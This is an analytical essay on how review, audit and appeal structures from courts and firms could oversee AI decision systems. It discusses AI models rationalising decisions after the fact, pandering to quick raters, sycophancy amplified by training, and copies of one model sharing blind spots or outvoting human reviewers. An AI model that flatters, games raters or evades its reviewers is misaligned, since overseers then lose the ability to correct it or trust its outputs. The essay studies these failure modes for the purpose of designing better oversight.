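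The developer wrote a program to check whether a claim goes further than its source. Comparing the two was easy once somebody had described how far each went, but getting that description from ordinary text still required a fallible model. The post concludes that the analogy helped the developer think about the problem but did not produce a new guarantee.

Checking reasons takes little work because nobody has to reopen the facts, but an AI system's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that requiring government agencies to explain AI-assisted decisions invites rationalisation after the fact and shows only that an agency can give a plausible explanation. Training could make this worse. If developers penalise a model only for badly reasoned decisions, they reward it for writing better reasons, whether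 or not the decisions improve. The method is safer when a reviewer can compare the reasons with the file, for example by confirming that a cited test result exists and supports the conclusion.

After a decision is annulled, the case also has to be decided again. Running the same model on the same file may produce the same answer with a more polished explanation, so giving the file to a different model or a person would be the equivalent of sending the case to a different court.

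### Checking only the process

Reviewers can step back further and examine how an organisation tests its AI system. Caputo calls his version of this "deference to audit". A court reviewing an agency's AI-assisted decision would ask whether the agency had documented the system's purpose and data, measured its performance, tried to make it fail, monitored it in use, logged changes and obtained independent confirmation of all this. It would not ask whether the decision itself was right. If the agency had taken these steps, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

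Courts already tend to review procedure instead when the substance becomes too technical. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during deliberations over an emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." An audit at least gives judges a better reason to defer.

One audit can also cover a million decisions. Under Caputo's proposal, it would need updating after a material change to the system, such as a shift in approval rates, in the factors behind its outputs or in its effects on different groups. But if an audit establishes a 1% error rate, a claimant still doesn't know whether her own case was decided wrongly. In the million-decision example, all 10,000 daily errors could remain uncorrected after a flawless audit. Process review is therefore a poor substitute for individual appeals, though an appeal reviewer can use it to judge how much deference the system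 deserves.

This kind of review can also produce excessive paperwork. Caputo describes a recent revision of a US air-quality standard that took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. He expects AI audits to be lighter because agencies can reuse them across decisions. That is plausible, but agencies would still have a motive to over-document to defend themselves in court. Judges can confirm that the documents exist but not that they are accurate, so the proposal also depends on competent auditors inside and outside the agency.

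### How to spend a hundred hours

Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewer hours, and 2% of its AI system's decisions are wrong. A six-minute check catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of correct decisions. An hour's review catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct decision.

| Use of the 100 hours | Decisions examined | Errors corrected | Wrongful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks alone | 1,000 | 8 | About 29 |
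| Full reviews alone | 100 | 1.8 | None |
| Quick checks, then full review of flagged decisions | About 728 | About 5.2 | None |

In the combined plan, the quick check flags 0.8% of decisions correctly (40% of the 2% that are wrong) and 2.94% mistakenly (3% of the 98% that are right). Each decision takes 0.1 hours for the quick check plus an average of 0.0374 hours for full review. At 0.1374 hours per decision, the budget covers about 728 decisions, of which between 14 and 15 are wrong. The quick check flags 5.8 of these wrong decisions, and full review confirms 90% of those flagged.

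Quick checks alone correct the most errors, but they also reverse almost four correct decisions for every error they fix. They would be better than the combined plan only if a wrongful reversal did less than about a tenth of the harm of an uncorrected error. That might be true when a reversal only means that a coding agent has to try again, but not when it takes a kidney away from the right patient.

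The best plan also depends on the error rate. Quick checks alone correct more decisions than they spoil only if more than about 7% of decisions are wrong. If more than about 73% are wrong, doing a quick check before a full review wastes time, because full reviewers would find plenty of errors without it. An organisation could plausibly have few errors among all its decisions but many among those that people appeal. It should then use quick checks to screen ordinary decisions and give appealed ones a full review immediately.

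Depth also affects deterrence. Suppose the 100 hours cover a pool of 10,000 decisions, and a decider's shortcut always produces a wrong answer. Quick checks catch 4% of shortcuts, the combined plan 2.6% and full reviews 0.9%. To make shortcuts unprofitable, the penalty would have to be about 26 times the gain from taking one with quick checks, 37 times with the combined plan and 110 times with full reviews. The figure for quick checks allows for the careful deciders they wrongly penalise. Shallow review of many decisions therefore deters shortcuts better than deep review of a few, provided that the shallow check can detect them.

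A quick check that catches 40% of errors on average may catch nearly all of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The combined plan lets almost nine errors through without further review, and they may all be of the same kind. To find out, overseers need to fully review a minimum number of unflagged decisions, chosen at random.

### When a quick check is enough to reverse

In the combined plan, a quick check can only send a decision on to full review. Deciders may behave differently if reviewers can also reverse a decision after only a quick check. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) models this possibility for the US Supreme Court, which sometimes overturns a ruling without full written arguments or a hearing. Supporters of this *summary reversal* say it corrects egregious errors and saves time for harder cases, while critics say it leads to mistakes.

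As in Cameron and colleagues' model, the players are a higher court and a lower court, each with its own limit on how intrusive a police search can be. Intrusiveness lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The higher court's limit is known and is above one half, so before learning the facts, that court expects the evidence to be admissible. It doesn't know whether the lower court is *aligned*, with the same limit, or *misaligned*, with a lower one.

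The game proceeds in three steps:

1. The lower court learns the facts and either admits or excludes the evidence.
2. The higher court sees the ruling but not the facts, and learns how much a full review would cost this time.
3. The higher court either pays for a full review, learns the facts and corrects any error, or decides without learning anything more whether to uphold or reverse.

The lower court dislikes being reversed by either route. Exclusions are the suspicious rulings, because a misaligned court excludes too much.

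Suppose the higher court's limit is two-thirds, half of lower courts are aligned, and misaligned courts want to exclude the evidence in every case. If every court followed its own view, half of all exclusions would be wrong, and the wrong ones would have more at stake on average than the right ones. The higher court would then do better to reverse every exclusion without review than to uphold them all. This threat raises compliance, because misaligned courts must admit the evidence from at minimum the least intrusive fifth of searches to keep the higher court from reversing every exclusion it doesn't review.

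But the threat also changes how the aligned court rules. When a search is too intrusive, the right ruling is to exclude the evidence, but that ruling looks suspicious, and the higher court may reverse it without examining the case. Admitting the evidence is wrong but less likely to be reversed. In close cases, where a wrong outcome does little harm, an aligned court will therefore admit evidence that both courts would want to exclude. Hirsch and colleagues call this *pandering*, ruling the way the reviewer expected before anyone looked at the facts. It never happens when full review is the only kind available, because a reviewer who learns the facts upholds every correct ruling.

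Suppose the cost of a full review varies between 0 and 1 on the same scale as the stakes, and a reversal lowers the lower court's payoff by 0.5. With full review only, the model's formulas imply that a misaligned court excludes evidence when intrusiveness is above 0.08, while an aligned court uses the correct limit of 0.67. Adding summary reversal raises the misaligned court's limit to 0.21, which is closer to correct. But it also raises the aligned court's limit to 0.78, so that court now wrongly admits the evidence in about a third of the cases where it should exclude it. Pandering is fairly safe because an admission has less than a 1% chance of a full review, while an exclusion has a 19% chance of being reversed unread.

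The higher court still gains overall in this example. The harm from wrong first rulings falls by about a third, which outweighs the loss of more than half of what full reviews contribute. Hirsch and colleagues explain that full reviews contribute less because the rulings now reveal more about the facts, so the court has less left to learn from a review.

In other cases the higher court is worse off. Suppose 74.5% of lower courts are aligned, but the misaligned ones are so determined to exclude evidence that only near-certain reversal restrains them. Aligned courts then stop excluding evidence altogether. Their new mistakes almost cancel the improvement in the misaligned courts, so the harm from first rulings falls by only 2%. Full reviews contribute half as much, and the higher court's total losses, including the cost of reviewing, rise by about 1%.

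The higher court could avoid this loss by promising not to reverse decisions without reading the case, but it has a reason to break the promise. When an exclusion arrives, the court knows that this judge did not pander, so reversing it can no longer cause pandering in that case. The damage comes when other judges learn to expect such reversals. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that rules or norms limiting summary reversal might therefore help the court they restrict. The combined plan in the budget example includes such a rule, since a quick check can start a full review but never reverse a decision.

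Harsher penalties for reversal are an unreliable remedy. They make misaligned courts more compliant, which reduces the need for summary reversal, but they also make aligned courts more afraid of being summarily reversed by mistake. Reviewers also have to reconsider which rulings are safe to ignore. In Cameron and colleagues' model, a conservative higher court never needs to review a conservative ruling by a more liberal court. But once judges pander, some of those rulings are wrong, and the higher court should occasionally review them.

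*Verifying the formal model in Hirsch, Kastellec, and Taboni*, a replication written by an AI agent, re-derived all ten of the original paper's formal results and found them sound. It cautions that the result about harm proves only that harmful cases exist. The extreme example is consistent with this, because the loss is small and depends on unusual assumptions. Access to summary reversal always helps the higher court when full review is burdensome enough, as full review of AI decisions may often be. Pandering is a more general concern, because it occurs in every equilibrium in which the higher court uses summary reversal.

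### Training on quick judgments

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, which are often made quickly. Rejecting a correct but surprising answer affects the model in roughly the same way that summary reversal affects an aligned judge.

The average accuracy of a quick check can hide this problem. Suppose 4% of correct answers look surprising and raters reject half of them. That accounts for only two of the three percentage points of wrongful rejections in the budget example. But if, in those same cases, raters approve 90% of the wrong answers they were expecting and only 50% of the correct ones, training will tend to reinforce the wrong answers.

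Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how far training magnifies such a bias. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and *sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong.) In the standard idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

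e^(β × reward),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The number β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

If the rewards are the approval rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and β is 5, training multiplies the odds of the expected wrong answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that originally gave that answer in 20% of these cases would then give it in 65%, while one that started at 1% would reach only 7%. Shapira and colleagues likewise find that the effect almost disappears when the original model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every setup they considered.

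In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. But human raters do not always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

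The differences between the collections suggest that the rating process matters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena, an open website where people vote on answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. AI raters can also favour agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down.

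These results make it plausible that a model would pander to hurried raters, but neither study compared quick ratings with careful ones, and agreeing with a user is not quite the same as matching a reviewer's expectations. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same cases, one with six-minute ratings and one with hour-long ratings, and compare their answers where the truth is surprising.

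Training also differs from the court model in two ways that affect the remedy. First, a judge who panders still knows the right answer and can return to it when the threat disappears, whereas training may leave a model with a lasting habit. Second, developers decide how to use ratings before training begins, so they can commit to a rule in a way that the higher court cannot. They could let a quick rating trigger a careful one and penalise the model only after the careful one, so that the model could give a correct but surprising answer without being penalised.

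That rule removes the pressure to pander, but a wrong answer that looks right would still pass the quick check and earn full marks. To discourage such answers, developers would also have to carefully rate some unflagged ones. They could also train the AI to explain surprising answers, which the lower court in Hirsch and colleagues' model cannot do. This would help an honest AI, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could mislead a hurried rater.

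### Adding a second reviewer only after a disagreement

Reviewers can also go deeper by asking for another opinion. US circuit courts normally assign three judges to an appeal from the start. Levmore, in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, argues that most appeals should begin with one. If that judge agrees with the lower court, the case ends. If the judge disagrees, a second appellate judge joins and the case is decided 2–1, with the trial judge's view counted as a vote.

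Levmore reasons that a judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be right than the judges who disagreed, and that the trial judge's opinion is also evidence. When a panel of three reverses by 2–1, the four judges who have considered the case are evenly split.

A simple calculation shows how much work this could save. Suppose that everyone judges independently and that each reviewer is right 80% of the time:

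| First decider's accuracy | Accuracy under Levmore's rule | Reviewers needed, on average | Accuracy with a fixed panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.2% | 1.44 | 89.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 | 89.6% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 1.23 | 89.6% |

If the first decider is as good as the reviewers, Levmore's rule is exactly as accurate as a panel that ignores the first decision, and it uses less than half as many reviewers. The panel does better when the decider is weak. When the decider is 95% accurate, both methods give worse results than leaving its decisions alone, though Levmore's rule does much less damage. In that case, reviewers could follow the clear-error approach and ask for a second opinion only when they are very confident that the decider is wrong.

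These figures depend heavily on reviewers judging independently. Judges who sit together influence one another, and a panel with mixed political views tends to rule differently from a uniform one. Copies of one AI model are even less independent. If a human reviewer disagrees with an AI decider and a copy of that decider gives the second opinion, the two AIs will probably outvote the human.

Fixed panels may still be worth the extra effort when a ruling sets a rule for later cases, because one reviewer's mistake could then affect thousands of decisions. For ordinary error correction, Levmore's rule, like the quick screen in the budget example, adds effort only where the first look finds a problem. Both methods miss an error if the first reviewer wrongly agrees with the decider.

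A second reviewer called in this way also knows that the first two disagreed. As with appeals, overseers could mix in some undisputed cases and hide the earlier answers.

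## Models of hierarchy: how many tiers of reviewers, and how large

A second reviewer can settle one disputed decision, but this doesn't show whether the first reviewer is generally careful. To find out, an organisation can have a second tier of reviewers check a sample of the first tier's work, a third tier check a sample of the second's, and so on.

Suppose that an AI system makes a million decisions a day and each tier reviews 2% of what the tier below has handled. The first tier examines 20,000 decisions, the second re-examines 400 of those, and the third re-examines 8. Because the numbers fall so fast, the higher tiers can afford much deeper review:

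| Tier | Decisions a day | Time spent on each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 10 minutes | 417 |
| Second | 400 | 1 hour | 50 |
| Third | 8 | 8 hours from each of three people | 24 |

About 85% of the staff work in the first tier, so the upper tiers add little to the cost. The overseers in the earlier example have only fifty hours a day between them, so they could give the top 8 decisions about six hours each, and AI reviewers would have to do the rest.

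Each of the million decisions has a 1 in 125,000 chance of reaching the third tier, so that tier corrects almost no errors itself. It can still deter shortcuts in the tiers below. By Becker's calculation, a 2% chance of review deters shortcuts if the penalty is more than 49 times the gain. If the third tier does its job, second-tier reviewers have a reason to check the first tier carefully. First-tier reviewers then have a reason to check the decider carefully, which deters the decider from taking shortcuts. But if the second tier did only half its reviews, the first tier's chance of being checked would fall to 1%. First-tier reviewers could then gain by skimming their files, and the decider could take shortcuts too.

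The upper tiers can learn little about how well the lower ones perform from random samples this small. If 1% of decisions are wrong and first-tier reviewers miss 30% of the errors in the decisions they review, they pass about 60 wrong decisions a day. The second tier's sample will include about one of these. If second-tier reviewers also miss 30%, then about once every 140 days the third tier will see an error that both lower tiers missed. The upper tiers could learn much more from cases brought to them by people who know something went wrong.

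### Why three tiers can be enough

In *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2006) conclude that if litigants select cases perfectly, the best hierarchy for correcting errors has exactly three tiers, counting the trial court. Their companion article, *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2005), summarises and extends the argument.

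Suppose a defendant owes either 100 or nothing. After the trial, both parties know which, but the judge may not. An appeal costs the appellant 10. All the judges want the right outcome. An appeals court discovers the truth with probability π. Otherwise it learns nothing from the file and reverses, because it assumes that only a party who wrongly lost would pay to appeal.

A party who wrongly lost will win the appeal whether or not the court discovers the truth, so it is worth spending 10 to gain 100. A party who rightly lost wins only if the court learns nothing, so an appeal is worth, on average,

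(1 − π) × 100 − 10.

This is negative if π is above 0.9. In general, if an appeal costs c and the stake is d, only wrongly losing parties appeal when

π > 1 − c/d.

Every appeal then succeeds, and no errors remain. If reviewers discover the truth often enough to make a bad appeal unprofitable, they can also treat an appeal as evidence of error without attracting appeals from everybody, which was Schwartz's objection.

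If the court discovers the truth only half the time, appeals no longer separate parties who wrongly lost from those who rightly lost. When the court is uncertain, it reverses 20% of the time, which is just enough for a party who rightly lost to break even by appealing. For every 100 parties who wrongly lost, 100 who rightly lost also appeal. The court corrects 60 errors and makes 10 new ones, so 50 errors remain.

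Adding a third tier can solve this problem. Suppose a top court discovers the truth more than 90% of the time, while the middle court is as unreliable as before. A party who rightly lost at trial might appeal and win if the middle court learned nothing. But the opponent, who knows that the second ruling is wrong, would appeal to the top court and win. The first party would have spent 10 for nothing, so they don't appeal. The middle court therefore hears only from people who wrongly lost, and it can safely reverse every ruling they appeal.

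Nobody then has a reason to appeal to the top court, so it hears no cases, and a fourth tier would have no errors left to correct. Cameron and Kornhauser argue that the top court can be so accurate because, with no other cases to hear, it could devote enormous effort to any that did arrive.

Like the budget of an audit team that finds nothing, such a court's budget would be easy to cut. The court must also be more accurate when appeals cost less. If AI cut the cost of an appeal from 10 to 0.1, the top court would have to discover the truth more than 99.9% of the time to discourage bad appeals.

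Real litigants don't select cases perfectly either. The 2006 chapter has a second model for this, in which the value of another tier depends on how often people appeal wrong decisions, how often they appeal right ones, and how many errors the new tier corrects and introduces. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. At each stage, people appeal half of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones, and reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong decisions they see and 20% of the right ones:

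| Tiers of appeal | Errors remaining | Reviews in the last tier added | Reviews for each error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | – | – |
| One | 376 | 630 | 5 |
| Two | 303 | 573 | 8 |
| Three | 259 | 539 | 12 |

Adding tiers would never reduce the number of errors below about 196, because at that point each new tier would introduce as many errors as it removed. More accurate reviewers would lower that minimum.

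### Ruling against the party who knows more

The three-tier result depends on each side being able to police the other's bad appeals. The 2005 article also covers the case where the defendant always knows the truth but the plaintiff learns it only some of the time. If a defendant who rightly lost persuades the middle court to reverse, a plaintiff who doesn't know the new ruling is wrong may not appeal it. If the middle court discovers the truth half the time and the costs are as before, the plaintiff has to know the truth in at least 80% of cases for the top court to remain idle.

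Cameron and Kornhauser also find an arrangement that eliminates errors even if the opponent knows less than this. A lower court that is unsure rules against the *informed* party, even if it thinks that party is probably right. The informed party appeals only if the ruling is wrong, whereas an uninformed party might not recognise an error.

Suppose that defendants are liable in 40% of 10,000 cases and that the trial court discovers the truth in 80% of cases. In the other 2,000, its best guess would be to rule for the defendant. It would then be wrong 800 times, and many of the wronged plaintiffs would not know it. If it rules against the defendant instead, it is wrong 1,200 times, but all of the wronged defendants know it and appeal. A middle court that discovers the truth 75% of the time corrects 900 of these rulings and, when unsure, also rules against the defendant. The other 300 defendants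 appeal to the top court, which corrects the remaining errors. The top court is no longer idle, and its workload depends on how often the lower courts discover the truth, so the organisation has to invest in every tier.

For an insurer, the informed party is often the claimant, who knows whether an accident happened. Under the model, the insurer's AI system would deny doubtful claims and rely on appeals to correct its errors. This is risky. If only one in ten wrongly denied claimants appealed, 1,080 of the 1,200 errors would stand, more than if the system had followed its best guess and nobody had appealed. Denying doubtful claims leaves fewer errors than that only if more than a third of wrongly denied claimants appeal.

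### Deciders and reviewers with their own preferences

All the judges in Cameron and Kornhauser's models want the right answer. In Shavell's basic model, where the right award is 100 and an appeal costs each side 10, a decider with other preferences can award anything from 90 to 110 without provoking an appeal. Adding a level of review can widen that range.

Suppose there are two levels of appeal, each costing 10. The top court would award 100, while the trial judge and the middle court would both prefer to award 150. The middle court can award 110, because the payer would save nothing by appealing to the top court. Appealing to the middle court would then cost the payer 120 in total, so the trial judge can award 120. Shavell proves that the first award can differ from the top court's preferred award by at most the sum of the appeal costs at all levels. With three levels at 10 each, the limit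 would be 30.

The actual deviation depends on what the middle court prefers. If it prefers 100, the trial judge can again go no higher than 110. If it prefers low awards, it would choose 90, and a trial judge who wants 150 could award only 100, which happens to be the correct amount. The top court's preferences influence the trial judge even when nobody appeals, but each costly step adds room for deviation. An organisation that fears bias in its middle tier could make appeals cheaper or let people appeal directly to the top.

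In Hübert's model, even unbiased judges can make biased rulings when one party can mount a stronger appeal. The model also limits Cameron and Kornhauser's advice to rule against the informed party. The party with more resources resembles their informed party because it is better at finding mistakes, but a judge leans against it only if she cares more about reaching the right outcome than about avoiding reversal.

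This bias can be large. Suppose building an appeal costs a plaintiff almost twice as much as a defendant (2 and 1.1 in the model's units). By Hübert's formula, a judge who doesn't mind reversal rules for the plaintiff when the chance that the plaintiff is right exceeds 30%. A judge who minds reversal six times as much as a wrong outcome does so only when that chance exceeds 56%. The appeals court may uphold these rulings even though it knows about the bias, because a ruling may still be more likely right than wrong if the loser fails to show an error.

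Bias in the lowest tier matters because most cases end there. Random assignment of cases, a common safeguard against bias, doesn't remove this kind. In Hübert's model it can even increase errors, because the judges who care most about a type of case also handle it most efficiently, and random assignment often sends those cases to other judges. An organisation could let human or AI reviewers specialise for the same reason, although reviewers who can choose their cases can also avoid awkward ones.

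### A tree of evaluators

Organisations that pay many people to do small checkable tasks, such as labelling images or marking homework, have to find out who did them carefully. They often compare each person's answers with everybody else's, but a group can defeat this by agreeing to give the same answer every time. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, describe a university class of 83 students who marked one another's homework. By the thirteenth assignment, about 60% of them were giving top marks to everything they reviewed. Students who marked honestly got low scores for accuracy because they disagreed with the rest.

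The simplest remedy is for the instructor to mark some submissions and penalise students whose marks differ. If each student reviews five submissions, an instructor with 100 students has to mark 13 to have a 50% chance of overlapping with any given student, and one with 1,000 students has to mark about 130. When instructors who used the same marking software started to do this, the share of students giving only top marks fell from 24.3% to 11.3%. The instructors also agreed with most of the top marks they checked. But the comparison was not a randomised experiment, and it tested only this flat scheme, in which one supervisor checks everybody.

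De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, prove that the supervisor's work in a flat scheme grows in proportion to the workforce, and they propose a tree instead. Its construction matches the 2% hierarchy exactly:

1. At the bottom, 20,000 workers do 50 tasks each, which covers a million tasks.
2. Above them, 400 workers each repeat one randomly chosen task from each of 50 people below, so they also do 50 tasks each.
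3. Above those, 8 workers do the same for the 400.
4. The supervisor repeats one task from each of the 8.

Each worker gets a penalty for disagreeing with the person above them on the task they share. Nobody knows which task is shared, and everybody does the same kind of work. If the workforce grows, the organisation adds another level, so the supervisor never has to do more than 50 tasks.

Suppose a worker with a 10% error rate could lower it by one percentage point with extra effort worth 0.1 per task, or 5 for all 50 tasks. If the person above is always right, the improvement reduces the expected penalty by 1% of the full penalty, so the full penalty has to be at least 500 to make the effort worthwhile. If the person above is wrong 10% of the time, some right answers incur the penalty and some wrong ones escape it. The same improvement then reduces the expected penalty by only 80% as much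 (1 − 2 × 10%), so the full penalty has to be at least 625. With a penalty of 625 in a flat scheme, the supervisor would have to check 80% of the workers, or 16,000 tasks instead of 8.

The proof assumes that the supervisor is accurate and works downward from there. The 8 workers just below face an accurate check, so their best choice is to keep their error rates under 10%. The 400 workers below them then face checks that are at least 90% accurate, and the penalty of 625 is large enough that their best choice is also to stay under 10%. The same argument applies at every further level, so the incentive does not weaken with depth. Careful work is also the only equilibrium, whereas schemes based on agreement among workers have a second one in which everybody gives the same lazy answer.

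Workers have to know which level they are on. Otherwise, each would reason that only 8 of 20,408 workers answer directly to the supervisor, and the lazy equilibrium would return. The scheme can work with some less able workers as long as the workforce is good enough on average. But tasks need answers that another worker can check, and workers must not be able to work out which tasks they share. The penalties are also harsh. Two people who are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions disagree 18% of the time, and in half of those cases the penalized worker was right. An employer would have to raise basic pay to compensate, or few people would take the job. AI reviewers don't need compensation, but training them on such a noisy penalty would take more examples.

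### Control lost between layers

The claim that discipline can reach any depth contradicts the common belief that large organisations become unmanageable. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) surveys economists' attempts to explain that belief. In 1967 Oliver Williamson assumed that each layer of management loses a fixed share of control. If 90% survives each layer, 73% survives three layers and 35% survives ten. He cited experiments in which a message changes as people pass it along a chain, although each person thinks they have kept everything important. His model didn't explain why the loss occurs.

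Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz modeled incentives within a firm in 1978 and found that adding layers need not cause a loss of control. In their model, supervisors as well as workers lose pay if a superior catches them shirking. An owner who can profitably motivate one layer of workers this way can repeat the arrangement at every layer, so the firm can grow without limit. This works only if employees can't predict when they will be checked. If they know when somebody is watching, they work only during those hours, and the owner's limited time then limits the size of the firm.

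Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combines the two approaches. The firm's output depends on the product of all the layers' efforts, so if nobody works at full effort, output shrinks with each added layer, and the firm has a maximum size. In the best arrangement, effort falls from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, and workers put in less effort as the hierarchy expands. Mookherjee objects that the multiplication is unexplained, since it's unclear why a supervisor's effort should matter except through its effect on subordinates.

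When warnings have to pass up through a review hierarchy, more real problems are lost at each tier. If three tiers each pass on 80% of the real problems they receive, only 51% reach the overseers. If the overseers instead draw their own sample from the original files, careless reviewers below can't keep problems out of that sample. Reading the files instead of the lower tiers' summaries also avoids the distortion that worried Williamson.

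Supervisors may also collude with the people they supervise. In a 1986 model by Jean Tirole, a supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it. A worker whose job is easy gains if the owner believes it is hard, so the worker bribes the supervisor to keep quiet. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence and by weakening the worker's incentives, which leaves less to gain from a bribe. Both measures cost money, but hiring the supervisor can still be worthwhile.

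Collusion can limit the size of a firm that grows by adding layers. Mookherjee also describes a model by Masatoshi Tsumagari in which supervisors have overlapping territories and the owner compares their reports. The firm can then grow without adding layers, and collusion doesn't limit its size. An organisation with many AI reviewers could likewise give some files to two of them and compare the results, which may be a better use of staff than adding another tier.

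### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Comparing reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently miss 20% of errors, all three miss a given error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Three identical reviewers still miss 20%, because they all miss the same errors.

Even a partial overlap in the errors that reviewers miss removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer separately misses about 11% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% of all errors, but all three together miss 10.1%. Ten reviewers would still miss 10%.

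Shared blind spots can also corrupt the incentives in the tree of evaluators. For numerical tasks, such as estimating the value of a claim, the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between the worker's figure and the superior's. If both undervalue back injuries by $500, there is no gap and no penalty. A worker who valued the injury correctly would be penalized for differing from the superior by $500. Training AI reviewers this way could therefore teach them a blind spot they did not start with. De Alfaro and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that biases average out to zero across the workforce, which is plausible for thousands of separate people but not for copies of one model.

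A second tier that shares the first tier's blind spots will rarely reverse it, and an organisation may mistake the low reversal rate for good work. The organisation can test for this by planting decisions with known errors and seeing which tiers catch them. As a further precaution, it can use people, or a model from a different developer, in at least one tier. Experiments on nested AI oversight measure how well weaker reviewers can check stronger systems.

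People should also review part of the random floor themselves, since AI reviewers will never escalate an error they can't detect. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the AI reviewers can't detect a tenth of those errors, 300 random decisions a day would include about two undetectable errors a week. The overseers might take some time to recognise a pattern, but they would have the evidence.

### One ruling, many decisions

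Once overseers find a pattern of errors, a change to the system's instructions or training can correct far more decisions than they review. If a flaw affects ten of the system's million daily decisions, such a change could prevent 3,650 errors a year. It wouldn't help people already harmed by the flaw, so the organisation would also have to reopen similar past cases.

Precedent corrects later court rulings, but courts seldom reopen final judgments. With AI decisions, reopening them could take much less work. If an appeal showed that an insurer's system had misinterpreted "emergency", the insurer could search its records for every denial that depended on that word and run those claims through the corrected system. If this changed 900 decisions, reviewers could check a random 100. If all 100 changes were right, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 900 were wrong. They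 would also have to sample denials that the search had missed or the rerun had left unchanged, because the correction might not cover every form of the mistake.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents describing how their models should behave, but terms such as "overwhelming evidence" leave much to interpretation. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that AI companies create internal courts to rule on such questions. Users could flag a response with a button, and the model could flag cases where it was unsure how its rules applied. An AI system would select flagged cases that raised unsettled questions of wide relevance, perhaps after checking that a minimum number of users had flagged the same issue. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would then choose which of these cases to hear.

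The court would investigate cases itself instead of relying on opposing lawyers, and members of the public could submit arguments. It would publish its decisions with reasons. The company would use these decisions as training examples for the next model, and current models could consult them when a similar question arose.

Darmon and Reed contrast this with the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. In five years, the Board issued fewer than 250 decisions while Meta made hundreds of billions of moderation decisions, so the Board reviewed roughly one in a billion. That could have been enough if each ruling had changed many other moderation decisions, but Meta applied the rulings only to "identical content with parallel context". The Board's members also worked part-time, and Meta could decline the Board's broader recommendations.

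The internal court is meant to avoid these problems because training can spread the reasoning behind a ruling across a model's behaviour. Darmon and Reed cite research by Meta and Anthropic in which models trained on a few very good examples applied moral norms to quite different cases. The proposal depends heavily on this, but a model might learn a ruling too narrowly and repeat the mistake in slightly different circumstances, or apply it too broadly and get cases wrong that it used to get right. The company should therefore test the retrained model on old cases before releasing it. A mistaken ruling would also spread as widely as a correct one, which is a good reason to have several judges.

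Darmon and Reed want the court inside the company because its members need technical knowledge and because only the company can change the model. This makes the court's rulings easier to carry out but the court less independent, since its members would be ruling on their employer's product. Darmon and Reed leave open whether outsiders, public officials or people elected by users might also serve.

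The proposed system for finding cases also has a gap, which the proposal's opening example illustrates. A chemical manufacturer uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare groundwater reports, and Claude works out that someone has falsified the figures and that a nearby town's water supply is contaminated. The manufacturer can press the button to flag the case but has no reason to, and the townspeople never see the conversation. The case won't reach the court unless Claude flags it. Even if Claude does, a rule that several users must raise the same issue could screen it out.

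## Field studies of human decision-makers under review

The models of audit, appeal and hierarchy depend on assumptions about how deciders respond to review. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on judges, local officials and sports umpires. The most convincing studies use a lottery or random assignment. When chance alone determines which decisions face review, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the review.

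### Reviewed drafts that fared no better

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who disagree with a decision about their benefits. A veteran who loses there can go to a specialised court, which often *remands* the case (sends it back for more work or a new decision). For nearly 15 years, a team of attorneys at the Board picked 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions at random and looked for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

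*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this lottery to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or the court remanded cases. At those review rates, the attorneys would have read roughly 30,000 to 60,000 drafts, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

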